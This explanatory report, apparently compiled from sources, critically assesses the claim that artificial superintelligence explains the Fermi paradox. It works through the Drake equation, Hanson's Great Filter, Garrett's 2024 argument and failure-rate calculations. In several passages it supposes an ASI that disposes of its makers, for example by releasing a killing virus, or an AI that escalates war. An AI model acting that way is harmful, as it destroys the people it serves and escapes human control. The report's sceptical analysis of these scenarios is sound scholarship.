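# Is Artificial Superintelligence the Great Filter? How to Judge the Claim

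## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

Some astronomers have proposed that artificial superintelligence (ASI) explains why nobody has found another civilisation. ASI means an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one yet. According to the proposal, civilisations elsewhere reach roughly humanity's level of technology, build ASI, and soon afterwards either die out or stop producing anything that instruments on Earth can detect. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) argues for the version in which they die out.

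### The Fermi paradox and the Great Silence

Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was, meaning extraterrestrials. The question has force because the Galaxy is large and old. It holds more than 100 billion stars, many of them older than the Sun. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that about half of the nearby stars broadly like the Sun are older than it is. They also calculate that a craft moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cross the Galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years wide, in a million years. It could have crossed 4,500 times in the 4.5 billion years since the Earth formed.

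Exploring the Galaxy would require stops along the way. In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) allowed for this by imagining self-replicating probes that stop at each destination to mine material for copies of themselves. He still estimated that they could reach every planet in the Galaxy in only a couple of million years, or perhaps twenty million at a hundredth of the speed of light.

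The Fermi paradox is the conflict between this expectation and the lack of any evidence of visitors or neighbours. The Great Silence, a term David Brin introduced, is only the observation that no sign of technology beyond Earth has been confirmed so far. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, but a person can accept the silence and reject the paradox. If civilisations hardly ever arise, we should expect to find no such signs.

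Researchers disagree about how much the observation covers. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 argued from the absence of visitors that humanity is alone. Vidal and colleagues call that argument flawed because nobody has searched systematically for probes or for traces of past visits. Their objection is fair for small objects but weaker for large ones. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in *The Great Filter* (1998) that people would know by now if someone had taken Jupiter apart or rebuilt most of the asteroid belt.

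The searches look for technosignatures, which are observable effects of technology. The astronomer Jill Tarter coined the word in 2007, and *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018) gives her definition: "evidence of some technology that modifies its environment in ways that are detectable". Narrow-band radio signals and laser pulses are the familiar examples, but probes, huge structures around stars and waste heat (the infrared radiation that any large use of energy must give off) also count. Tarter added that such evidence would show that technologists had existed "at least at some time". A beacon or a structure can stay visible long after its builders have gone. According to *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022), nothing rules out the possibility that signs of technology last longer than signs of life.

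### The Drake equation

In 1961 the radio astronomer Frank Drake needed an agenda for a small meeting on whether it made sense to listen for alien signals. He listed what one would have to know in order to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, and he realised that multiplying the items together gave the number itself:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- N is the number of civilisations in the Galaxy whose signals are detectable at one time.
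- R is the number of suitable stars that form each year.
- fp is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- ne is the number of planets in each such system with an environment suitable for life.
- fl is the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears.
- fi is the fraction of life-bearing planets on which intelligence evolves.
- fc is the fraction of intelligent species that develop a detectable technology.
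- L is the number of years for which a civilisation communicates detectably.

The SETI Institute's *Drake Equation* compares the calculation to finding the size of a university's student body, which is the number of new students each year multiplied by the years each one stays. The first six factors give the number of new civilisations per year, and L is how long each one transmits.

In 1961, astronomers knew only R with any confidence. They have since measured fp fairly well and ne less well, but the other factors remain guesses. Even one person's guesses can vary. In an interview in *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, Drake put R at 10, fp at 0.8, ne at 3, each of the next three factors at 1, and L at 10,000 years. Those values multiply to 240,000 civilisations. He usually gave a total of 10,000, which assumes about one new civilisation a year instead of 24.

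Drake called L, the average time a civilisation stays detectable, the factor that people know least about. ASI would act through this factor. Because L is an average, a few long-lived exceptions can dominate it. In Drake's example, 99 per cent of the Galaxy's civilisations are detectable for 70 years and the remaining 1 per cent for a billion, which makes the average about ten million years. Any explanation that relies on a short L must therefore leave almost no long-lived exceptions.

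L is also ambiguous. Drake noted that it can mean how long a civilisation exists or how long others could detect it. Vidal and colleagues define it as the average lifetime of any technosignature, which allows for traces that outlast the civilisation that made them. A civilisation could therefore have a high L under one definition and a low L under another.

### The Great Filter

The Drake equation in its original form counts civilisations that stay at home and transmit. It has no term for one that spreads from star to star, and that is the kind that would be hardest to miss. Hanson began from the absence of such expansion. He listed the steps that lead from dead matter to it:

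1. the right star system, including organic compounds
2. something that reproduces, such as the molecule RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. where humanity is now
9. a "colonization explosion", meaning expansion outward through the Galaxy and beyond

The list is deliberately incomplete. Astronomers see no trace of the ninth step, although about a billion trillion stars have had a chance to produce it. At least one step must therefore be far less likely than it looks. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever keeps nearly all matter from reaching the end of the path.

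The filter may be spread across several steps. Hanson roughly counted eleven hard steps, some of them subdivisions of those above, and estimated that they could explain the silence if about one case in a hundred passed each step on average. At that rate, one case in 10²² would pass all eleven, and a billion trillion is 10²¹. ASI could therefore be one part of the Great Filter.

The location of the hard steps matters because humanity has already passed the first seven. If the origin of life or of complex cells is the rare event, humanity is a lucky exception and the silent sky is no sign of danger ahead. If all seven steps are easy, a great many worlds have reached step eight, and something between steps eight and nine has stopped nearly all of them. Humanity would have no reason to expect better luck, which is why Bostrom hoped that probes would find Mars lifeless. ASI is a candidate for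 what stops civilizations at that stage. Hanson guessed that most of the filter lies earlier, in the evolution of life and intelligence, which he thought was the part people understand least.

### Four premises

The claim that ASI explains the Great Silence rests on four premises:

1. Civilisations like ours arise fairly often.
2. Nearly all of them build ASI before they settle beyond their home planet.
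3. This nearly always ends or silences them.
4. Nothing visible outlasts them.

If the first premise fails, ASI has little left to explain. Opinion on this premise is very divided. Drake thought that life, intelligence and technology follow almost inevitably on a suitable planet. According to Hanson, many biologists expect a large filter before tool-using intelligence and point out that tool use on the human scale has evolved only once.

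The second premise is that almost every civilisation develops ASI before it has self-sufficient settlements on several worlds. A civilisation that already had such settlements might lose one to its own machines and carry on elsewhere. The third premise is the closest to ordinary worries about dangerous AI.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook. A machine that kills its makers may go on operating as a successor AI, and a telescope a hundred light years away could detect its activity as readily as theirs. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, goes further and argues that AI makes the Fermi paradox harder to resolve, because machines need no life support, can lie dormant for long periods and can fail in large numbers without ruining the enterprise. By Ivliev's order-of-magnitude estimate, a single civilisation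 with self-extending robotic industry in space could fill the stars within its reach with probes in about ten million years. The estimate assumes such industry is possible, but it is enough to show that the claim could fail even if premise three is true.

The claim needs all four premises to be true, so confidence in the whole must be lower than confidence in the parts. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 per cent likely, given the earlier ones, should think the whole claim is only about 41 per cent likely. The 80 per cent is a person's confidence in a premise, whereas "nearly all" in the premises refers to a share of civilisations, which has to be much closer to 100 per cent.

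### Two versions with different predictions

The words "ends or silences" cover two different stories. In the destruction version, ASI or the race to build it ends the civilisation. In the silence version, the civilisation or its AI survives but astronomers cannot detect it. Garrett has proposed both. A year after his paper on destruction, *Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025) suggested, as an alternative to self-destruction, that advanced civilisations may be abundant and long-lived but invisible to present search methods.

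Suppose the inhabitants of a planet 200 light years away start powerful radio broadcasts and build ASI a century later. In the destruction version, the ASI releases a virus that kills everyone, and the machines stop running soon afterwards. A sensitive enough radio telescope on Earth, if it were observing the planet in the right century, would pick up a hundred years of broadcasts and then nothing. There would be no heat from later industry and no probes.

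In the silence version, the same planet's ASI redesigns its technology within a few decades, the old transmitters fall out of use because something better has replaced them, and the civilisation flourishes for another million years. (Drake expected a similar change on a small scale for humanity. He thought that after some 70 years of strong broadcasting, the Earth's visibility would soon start to decrease, because cable and direct satellite television are better ways of reaching people's homes.) The radio telescope records the same thing as before, a century of signals followed by quiet. An infrared telescope might record a difference, because a thriving civilisation uses energy. *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) lists waste heat from very large structures among the signs that should remain detectable whatever technology produces them.

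We therefore cannot tell the two versions apart from radio silence alone. The destruction version predicts short-lived civilisations that leave ruins at most. The silence version predicts old civilisations that we might still find by searching for heat or large structures, unless they also use little energy or hide their energy use well. In the terms of the Drake equation, destruction shortens a civilisation's life, while silence shortens only its detection window, the period in which its technology produces signs our instruments can detect.

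### A danger to humanity and a cause of silence

Whether ASI seriously endangers humanity is a separate question from whether it explains why we see no other civilisations. Suppose it destroys half of the civilisations that build it. It would be one of the worst dangers humanity has ever faced, but it would explain almost nothing about why we see no others, because 500 out of every 1,000 would survive. Even at a death rate of 99 per cent, ten would survive, and any one of them could in principle spread across the Galaxy in the time available.

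Bostrom argued that a candidate for the filter has to destroy virtually all advanced civilisations, so a high chance of destroying ours is not enough. A temporary collapse does not qualify either, because a few thousand years of recovery is almost nothing on the timescale of the Galaxy. Hanson's standard was stricter. He noted that even if only one world in a million at humanity's stage escaped nuclear war or ecological disaster, most of the filter would still need another explanation.

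A person can thus be very worried about ASI and still reject it as an explanation of the silence, and refuting the cosmic claim would not show that ASI is safe. If the silence version is right, ASI could also explain the quiet sky without having harmed anyone.

To judge the claim, this report starts with Garrett's 2024 argument and its arithmetic, followed by a calculation of how often civilisations would have to fail. It then covers how ASI could end a civilisation, whether every civilisation would encounter ASI before spreading, whether the AI would outlast its makers and remain detectable, and whether a survivor could become undetectable. The report then covers searches of the sky and what the lack of detections implies for humanity's chances.

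## Checking Garrett's argument and its arithmetic

### Short lifetimes before AI

The idea that civilisations are common but short-lived is older than worries about ASI. The German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner argued for it in the journal *Science* in 1961. Time's *Advice from Space* reported his view that planets suitable for life may be fairly common and that some may have inhabitants who can send radio messages between the stars. He restated his case in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication* (1973). He calculated that if each of the Galaxy's two billion habitable planets has one technological period of 100,000 years, about 40,000 technological civilisations exist at a time. He called the 100,000 years "just a free guess" and listed several crises that might end the period sooner, including war. If the great powers replace their weapons every seven years, and each replacement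 carries a 10 per cent risk of war, then after 46 years war is more likely than not to have happened.

The astronomer Carl Sagan (1963), in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, estimated that a new technical civilisation appears every ten years. Fewer than ten would exist at a time if they all destroyed themselves within a century. If they all survived that century, he thought they might last more than 100 million years, and the Galaxy would then hold more than ten million of them. Sagan found von Hoerner's lifetimes very pessimistic. He guessed that at least a few per cent of civilisations survive, which raised the average lifetime, L, to ten million years and the number of civilisations, N, to a million. He and Iosif Shklovskii returned to the question in their 1966 book *Intelligent Life in the Universe*.

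The main fear in those years was nuclear war. Mark Bailey, who headed a department at the US National Intelligence University, proposed AI instead in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023), a year before Garrett did. He argued by elimination. He used the Copernican principle, the assumption that Earth is a typical planet of its kind, to reject the explanation that life is rare. He thought natural disasters were too infrequent to be the filter, climate change too slow, and nuclear weapons too tightly controlled. That left technologies that are harder to control, particularly AI. He compared advanced AI to a second intelligent species and pointed to what happened to the Neanderthals when they met modern humans. Bailey did not estimate L, and he acknowledged that there is no astrobiological evidence yet that AI is the filter.

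Garrett's dismissal of the possibility that life is rare is the weak step in his argument. Anyone who asks how common intelligent life is lives on a planet that has it, however rare it is, so our existence is poor evidence that the Earth is typical. Von Hoerner had noticed the same bias when he discussed how many stars have planets, since only someone living on a planet could ask that question.

### From AI to a lifetime of 100 to 200 years

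Garrett published his paper in the journal *Acta Astronautica* in June 2024. Its argument has five steps:

1. Other technical civilisations arise in the Galaxy, and they develop AI and then ASI early in their technical history.
2. Even before ASI, rival groups turn AI into weapons. AI makes decisions so fast that a conflict could go far beyond what anyone intended, perhaps as far as nuclear war.
3. ASI does not need its makers, and it might get rid of them because they take up energy and space.
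4. Settlements on other planets would protect a civilisation, but they take longer to establish than ASI takes to build.
5. Almost all technical civilisations therefore collapse soon after they adopt AI widely, which gives an L of roughly 100 to 200 years.

Garrett based the 100 to 200 years on our own timeline rather than on a model of how civilisations fail. He explained the reasoning most clearly in an article for The Conversation, where he counted 80 years from 1960, roughly when people became able to exchange signals between the stars, to 2040, an estimated date for ASI. In the article he put the typical lifetime at under 100 years, while the paper's conclusion allows "a few hundred". These differences matter little, because the rest of the calculation is much less certain. A bigger problem is that the figure comes from a single civilisation, which has neither built ASI nor collapsed.

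### The calculation

To get from L to a number of civilisations, Garrett used the Drake equation and grouped its other six factors into two sets of three. The astronomical factors (star formation, planets and suitable environments) multiply to about 0.1. The biological and social factors (life, intelligence and technology) also multiply to about 0.1, on optimistic assumptions. The equation then becomes:

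N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

An L of 100 years gives one civilisation in the Galaxy at a time, and an L of 200 years gives two.

A birth rate of 0.01 per year means one new civilisation per century. If each lasts a century, it ends on average about when the next begins. If each lasts two centuries, two usually overlap. With the 80-year lifetime from Garrett's article, N is 0.8, so the Galaxy would have no civilisation for part of the time.

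Garrett took his astronomical factor of 0.1 from Prantzos's *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (2020). Prantzos started with about eight new stars a year, averaged over the history of the Galaxy. He counted a tenth of them as suitable because they have about the Sun's mass and live long enough for intelligence to evolve. About a fifth of such stars have a planet roughly the size of the Earth and as far from its star as the Earth is from the Sun. The product is 0.16, or about 0.1.

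He thought the last fraction was optimistic and that later work would probably lower the result by a factor of a few. But he left out red dwarfs, the small stars that are the most common kind, and including them would increase the number of planets ten- to twentyfold. The astronomical factor could therefore be wrong by a factor of about ten, though the biological factor could be wrong by far more.

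### If life is rarer

A biological factor of 0.1 means that one suitable planet in ten eventually produces a technical civilisation. Garrett called such values "highly optimistic" and noted that biologists suggest values many powers of ten smaller, but he used only the optimistic value in his calculation. The table repeats the calculation with smaller biological factors and keeps the astronomical factor at 0.1.

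| Biological factor | Average time between new civilisations | N if L is 200 years | N if L is 10,000 years | N if L is 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Garrett) | 100 years | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| A thousand times smaller | 100,000 years | 0.002 | 0.1 | 10 |
| A million times smaller | 100 million years | 0.000002 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| A billion times smaller | 100 billion years | 0.000000002 | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 |

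N can be below one even though humanity exists. Prantzos showed that it then represents the fraction of time during which the Galaxy has any civilisation. If the biological factor is a thousand times smaller than Garrett's and L is 200 years, some civilisation is transmitting for 200 years out of every 100,000. Each civilisation would almost certainly be alone while it lasted, although others might have existed long before.

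With factors this small, a short L is no longer needed to explain the silence, and the sky would be quiet whether or not ASI is dangerous. If the biological factor is a million times smaller than Garrett's, civilisations must last 100 million years on average before N reaches one. If it is a billion times smaller, N stays below one even if civilisations last as long as the Galaxy has existed, about ten billion years.

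Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth. Prantzos pointed out that nothing sets a lower limit on the biological factor, and that evolutionary biologists argue for a low chance of intelligence. Garrett cites Tsumura (2020), *Estimating survival probability using the terrestrial extinction history*, for the biologists' values, but Tsumura estimated only the chance that life on Earth would survive from its beginning to the present, at about 0.15. A reduction that modest would not by itself lead to the table's lower rows.

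Hanson's count of hard steps relies on the hard-steps model, the best-known argument that intelligence is very rare. However, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) sets out substantive arguments against that model. A factor of 0.1 is therefore possible, but Garrett's result depends heavily on it, and he gives no reason to prefer it.

### Consistency and support

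Garrett correctly concludes that a short communicative phase is "consistent with the null results" of the searches, which have found nothing. The common mistake is to read this consistency as evidence that civilisations are short-lived. A result supports one explanation over another only if it was more likely under the first, and an unsuccessful search is at least as likely if life is rare as it is if L is short.

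Suppose, for illustration, that searches so far would have detected one in every thousand civilisations transmitting in the Galaxy.

- If ASI keeps N at 2, the chance of having found nothing is 99.8 per cent.
- If life is so rare that nobody else is transmitting, the chance is 100 per cent.
- If 10,000 civilisations are transmitting, the chance is about 0.005 per cent.

In this example, the null result is strong evidence against a crowded Galaxy, but it barely helps us choose between ASI and rare life. Someone who thought these two equally likely before the searches should think rare life only very slightly more likely afterwards.

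The same applies to other causes of a short L, because the equation includes only how long a civilisation lasts, not why it ends. Nuclear war would give the same N if it happened at the same time. So would depopulation, which Dougan's *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) proposes as the way civilisations die out. Dougan expects machines and AI to fill in for the missing people, but only as tools that stop operating once the species is extinct, so a radio astronomer could not distinguish this outcome from Garrett's.

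The silence is also consistent with lifetimes much longer than 100 to 200 years. If we keep Garrett's birth rate but raise L to 10,000 years, there are 100 civilisations at a time, and Prantzos's formula puts neighbours typically about 8,000 light years apart. Garrett expects that radio leakage like ours would be extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars, so astronomers could easily have missed all 100. A lifetime of 100,000 years would explain the absence of visitors about as well as a lifetime of 200, because in Prantzos's model civilisations that expand at less than a hundredth of the speed of light need more than about a million years to fill the Galaxy.

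### Telescopes that see little of the sky

A powerful directed transmission, such as a military radar beam, is much stronger than leakage, and Garrett notes that telescopes could detect one across interstellar distances. But large radio dishes and arrays observe only a small patch of sky at once. If only a handful of civilisations exist in the Galaxy, the chance that one of them lies in that patch is very small. To find them, astronomers would need an instrument that watches all or nearly all of the sky, which is far beyond what they have now. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), a commentary on the paper, calls this "a telling point".

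The point about telescopes is a good one, but it weakens the null result as evidence for Garrett's claim. It explains how astronomers could have missed the one or two civilisations he predicts, but they could have missed a great many more for the same reason. If the searches in the invented example would have detected one in a million civilisations instead of one in a thousand, the chance of finding nothing in a Galaxy with 10,000 transmitting civilisations rises from 0.005 per cent to 99 per cent. The null result would then be hardly any evidence that civilisations are few, let alone that ASI is the reason.

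Garrett also appeals to the absence of civilisations that use the energy of a whole star or galaxy, evidence that does not depend on catching a brief radio signal. He takes it to reinforce the idea of a filter that stops civilisations within a few centuries of their emergence. The absence suggests that few or no civilisations reach that scale of energy use, but it does not show when the others stopped, since we would see the same absence if most planets had never produced a living cell.

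### What the paper assumes

A reader commenting on the Centauri Dreams article objected that Garrett seems to assume his conclusion and then fit the evidence to it. This is partly fair. Garrett openly assumes that civilisations arise and go on to develop ASI, and he presents the filter as a hypothesis to examine. It is reasonable to ask whether a set of assumptions agrees with the data, but his argument also depends on several further assumptions that he does little to defend.

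The largest assumption is that catastrophe is nearly universal. Garrett says that AI could escalate a war and that ASI could wipe out its makers, but he does not estimate how often these dangers would be fatal. Yet when he applies the Drake equation, he assumes that almost all technical civilisations collapse.

He also assumes that other civilisations resemble ours. On Earth, AI is advancing faster than the settlement of other planets, and he expects the same pattern everywhere. He adds that it is probable that all technical civilisations will misjudge the effects of AI. Centauri Dreams objected to the word "probable", calling it "so soaked in our own outlook". We cannot tell from one example how much civilisations differ, and the argument works only if they differ very little in this respect.

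Garrett's L of 100 to 200 years depends on a third assumption, that any successor AI also dies out or stops emitting detectable signals within that time. Yet he remarks that machine civilisations would be well suited to space travel.

Garrett's practical advice is also in tension with his explanation of the silence. He uses the short L to urge governments to regulate AI, though he doubts that regulation will work, and to speed up the settlement of other planets. If humanity can save itself in these ways, other civilisations can too, and those that succeed will raise the average L. The argument explains the silence only if nearly all civilisations fail, so it can also serve as a warning only if success is possible but extremely rare.

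## Calculating how often civilisations would have to fail

Garrett's argument requires nearly every civilisation to fail, but he does not work out how close to all of them "nearly" has to be. Suppose that n civilisations have reached humanity's level of technology, that each fails to become lastingly visible with probability p, and that none affects the fate of another. The sky stays silent only if every one of them fails, and the chance of that is p multiplied by itself n times:

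chance of silence = pⁿ

A civilisation fails if it dies out or survives unseen, so the formula applies to both the destruction and silence versions of the claim. It succeeds if it does something we would have noticed by now, such as visible expansion, which means spreading beyond its home system on a scale that present instruments could detect.

The table gives the failure rate at which silence is as likely as not.

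| Civilisations (n) | Failure rate needed (p) | Success rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 1 in 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999993 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 50,000,000 | 0.999999986 | 1 in 72 million |

The success rate allowed is about 0.7 divided by n, so ten times as many civilisations make the limit ten times as strict.

The last row follows from Garrett's birth rate of one civilisation per century. That rate produces 50 million civilisations over five billion years, roughly the second half of the Galaxy's history. At most about 1.4 in 100 million can have succeeded. A filter that stopped 99.9 per cent of the 50 million would have let 50,000 through.

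Replacing the even chance of silence with another standard changes the result little. Accepting a 5 per cent chance of silence allows about 6 successes in 100 million. The number of civilisations matters far more. If they arise a thousand times less often than Garrett assumes, there have been 50,000, and one in 72,000 can succeed while leaving an even chance of silence. If they arise a million times less often, there have been 50, and about one in 70 can succeed. With fewer civilisations, ASI therefore doesn't have to stop as large a share of them, but there is also less silence for it to explain.

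### Which civilisations count

The count n should include only civilisations whose success we would have noticed. If we would have noticed one success in a hundred, the limit for 50 million civilisations rises from 1.4 in 100 million to 1.4 in a million.

Only a small share of the Galaxy's planets count when the evidence is radio signals. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) modelled planets that pass at random from no life to primitive life, intelligence and a space age, with setbacks on the way. They assumed that we could detect a civilisation up to 500 light years away, a region that holds about two million stars, and only if its signals reached Earth during the roughly 65 years that we have been listening with radio telescopes. For each planet, they calculated the chance that no such signal from it had reached us, then multiplied these chances together. This is pⁿ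 with a separate p for every planet.

Spahn and Teufl ran the model with 100,000 random combinations of settings. The median chance that we would have received a signal was below 0.42, and it was below 0.06 if planets typically take as long as the Earth did to produce a space age. Radio silence is therefore unsurprising under many of their settings. But they only considered average space ages of 10 to 10,000 years, so the result comes partly from assuming short lifetimes.

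Far more civilisations count if success means visible expansion, because one that began spreading anywhere in the Galaxy a hundred million years ago could have reached us by now. The figure of 50 million applies to this kind of success, and it may even be too low. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) calculated what happens if self-copying probes also cross between galaxies, depending on how often expansions start, how fast they move and when the first could have begun. If they move at a tenth of the speed of light and the first could have begun 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, more than about one expansion per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. Close to the speed of light, one per billion galaxies would be enough.

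If every galaxy had produced 50 million civilisations, a limit of one expansion per million galaxies would mean that only about one civilisation in 50 trillion could succeed. This extreme requirement assumes that expansion never stalls. Kipping reviews models in which it does stall because probes have a limited range, settlers control their numbers, or the spread leaves large gaps. He prefers the simple model as a baseline, and cites an objection that Jason Wright and colleagues call the "monocultural fallacy", which is that an explanation is doubtful if it needs every civilisation to behave the same way. The same objection applies to the idea that they all let ASI destroy them.

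### When failures share a cause

The formula pⁿ assumes that civilisations fail independently, like separate tosses of a coin. They might instead all fail for the same reason, and we may not know whether such a reason exists.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that ASI causes every civilisation to fail, and a 90 per cent chance that each civilisation independently fails with a probability of 0.9. With 1,000 civilisations, silence is certain in the first case. In the second, the probability that all of them fail is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, so silence is practically impossible. The overall chance of silence is therefore about 10 per cent.

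In the example, the ASI explanation has a one in ten chance of producing silence. It is easy to get a far lower figure by averaging the failure rates first. The average is 0.91, which is not the rate in either of the two possible worlds, and 0.91 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 10⁻⁴¹. Someone who did the calculation in this order would wrongly dismiss the ASI explanation.

The claim can therefore still hold if civilisations fail from a shared cause. The best candidates are facts about technology, which would be the same everywhere, like the laws of physics. For example, there might be no method of controlling ASI that works for long, whoever tries it. The monocultural objection is weaker against such a fact than against a shared habit or political failing, though civilisations would still have to build the ASI.

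Physical events can also link the fates of civilisations. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports that Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel showed that enough correlation between planets affects the Great Filter argument. Sandberg and his co-authors checked two possible sources of correlation, life that spreads from planet to planet and gamma-ray bursts that strike many planets at once, and found that the effect was modest.

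Even with a shared cause, silence in the example cannot be much more likely than the trap itself, so anyone making the argument has to show that a trap is plausible. The trap must also catch almost every civilisation. If it catches 99.9 per cent of civilisations instead of all of them, the chance of silence among 1,000 drops from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent, and among 50 million it is effectively zero. A shared cause makes an extremely high failure rate everywhere easier to believe, but the rate must still meet the limit in the table.

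### A single hurdle or a danger that returns every year

As Garrett describes it, ASI is close to a one-time danger. A civilisation builds it and either perishes or survives. For only one in 72 million to survive, ASI has to be almost certain to destroy a civilisation that builds it. A danger that recurs every year could leave equally few survivors with a much lower risk each year, because the risks accumulate.

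The physician John Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, worked this out for engineered diseases. His model uses two numbers. E is the number of people, groups or states able to end the civilisation, and P is the chance per year that any one of them does so. The chance of surviving for y years is:

(1 − P)^(E × y)

Half of all civilisations have gone silent after about 0.7/(E × P) years. If a million people have the means (E) and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using them (P), the yearly risk is about one in 1,000 and the median survival time is about 700 years. Half of the remaining civilisations fail in each 700-year period after that. After 80 of these periods, or 56,000 years, one civilisation in 10²⁴ is left.

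At the same yearly risk, Garrett's 50 million civilisations would reach the limit of one survivor in 72 million after about 18,000 years. That is too little time for any of them to spread across the Galaxy, even at close to the speed of light. The claim about ASI would be easier to defend if the danger recurred in this way, for instance if each new group that built an ASI created a new risk. Sotos allows for something similar, since machine intelligences that could end a civilisation would count towards E.

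He had some evidence for E. In the medical database PubMed, about 1.5 million names appeared on papers about genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015, and about 180,000 of them appeared on five or more. Not all of these people could build a weapon, but the counts indicate how many might be able to use a dangerous new method if one appeared. He had no comparable data for P. He called one in a billion optimistic, and nobody can check that figure for humans, let alone for other species.

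The result also depends on the danger persisting. If civilisations found a lasting defence after 2,000 years, about one in seven would still be alive, and the risk would stop accumulating. Sotos replies that defences may never catch up. If biology allowed a million different attacks and each took a year to counter, the danger would last a million years, and each remedy would still have to reach the population in time. Settling other planets would also improve the odds of survival, because he treats each inhabited planet as a separate civilisation with its own risk. But he expects advanced biotechnology to arrive before interstellar travel, which is far harder, since everyone wants cures for disease.

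His assumption that all civilisations face the same risk is harder to defend. Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred is so careful, or so lucky in its biology, that its yearly risk is 10,000 times smaller. Nearly all of these would still exist after 56,000 years, so about 1 per cent of all civilisations would survive, rather than one in 10²⁴.

Sotos points out that differences in P shorten survival. This is true of differences between people within one civilisation, because a single person determined to cause disaster may be enough. Differences between civilisations lengthen it, because the safest ones come to make up nearly all of the survivors. So although a yearly danger removes the need for one enormous catastrophe, safe civilisations must still be rarer than about one in 72 million, and it is hard to see why they would be that rare without a shared cause.

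### Self-destruction as an input to a simulation

Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) simulated the history of the Galaxy in *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. In their simulation, Sun-like stars formed with Earth-like planets, life began and evolved on those planets, and exploding stars wiped some of it out. Of the three parameters they examined, the probability of self-annihilation most affected the number and age of intelligent species.

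Cai and colleagues chose the probability of self-destruction, so their results are not evidence that real civilisations destroy themselves. They set it at 0, 0.5 or 0.99, and the program applied it once in every million-year step. In the runs where life began readily and took about three billion years to become intelligent, the highest counts of civilisations were about 5.4 million, 2,880 and 40 respectively. The counts fell because the program removed more civilisations, and they would have fallen in the same way if no real civilisation had ever destroyed itself. The researchers write that "by no means do we attempt to estimate" the probability, and they take no position on whether it is high.

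Even their harshest setting, a 99 per cent risk spread evenly over a million years, gives a median lifetime of about 150,000 years, roughly a thousand times as long as the one Garrett proposes.

Cai and colleagues also concluded that the rate at which life begins hardly matters, because making that rate a million times lower changed the counts little. This is puzzling because, by their formula, the lower rate would leave life on only about 1 per cent of planets after ten billion years, so the counts should have fallen steeply.

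### Whether the silence needs a late filter

All of these calculations start from a large number of civilisations. Sandberg and his co-authors, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that confidence in that number is unjustified. They objected to the habit of multiplying single best guesses for each factor of the Drake equation and treating the product as a reasonable estimate.

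"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the problem with a simple example. Nine factors determine whether a civilisation arises at a given star, and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine middle values, 0.1 each, gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if a computer repeatedly picks each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty in about 21 per cent of cases, because several factors sometimes turn out low together. The mathematics is the same as for a shared cause, because each factor has one true value for the whole galaxy and a mistake about it applies to every star.

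Sandberg and colleagues then did this with the real Drake equation. They first randomly combined the values that other researchers had published for each factor, which gave a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They next used their own ranges. The widest by far was for the origin of life, where they centred the rate on one origin per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. That leaves about one chance in six that life starts on fewer than one such planet in 10⁵⁰.

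With these ranges, the chance that we are alone was 52 per cent for the Galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. Taking the silence into account raised the figures to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the Galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe, depending on the kind of evidence used. If these numbers are roughly right, an empty sky should not surprise us, and we don't need ASI or any other late filter to explain it.

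One objection to "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" is that its result depends on the range chosen for the origin of life, which is a matter of judgement. Not knowing how life begins is different from having evidence that it rarely does. The average number of civilisations in the calculation was 27 million, even though the median was below one. The paper presents its result as a description of our knowledge, not as proof that we are alone. However, published estimates gave a similar result without the paper's own range for the origin of life. The chance of being alone in the Galaxy was also still 41 per cent when every factor except the origin of life was set to its most optimistic published value.

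A second reply is that Sandberg and colleagues allowed for less uncertainty about what happens after a civilisation develops technology than about the earlier steps. They let the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable vary only between 0.01 and 1, and the lifetime between 100 and 10 billion years. Someone who thinks ASI might stop all but one civilisation in a billion would want a much wider range for that fraction. They acknowledge that their conclusion, which puts the unlikely step in the past, could change if detectability were radically uncertain, or if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven powers of ten. A late filter therefore remains possible, even though their argument removes the need for one.

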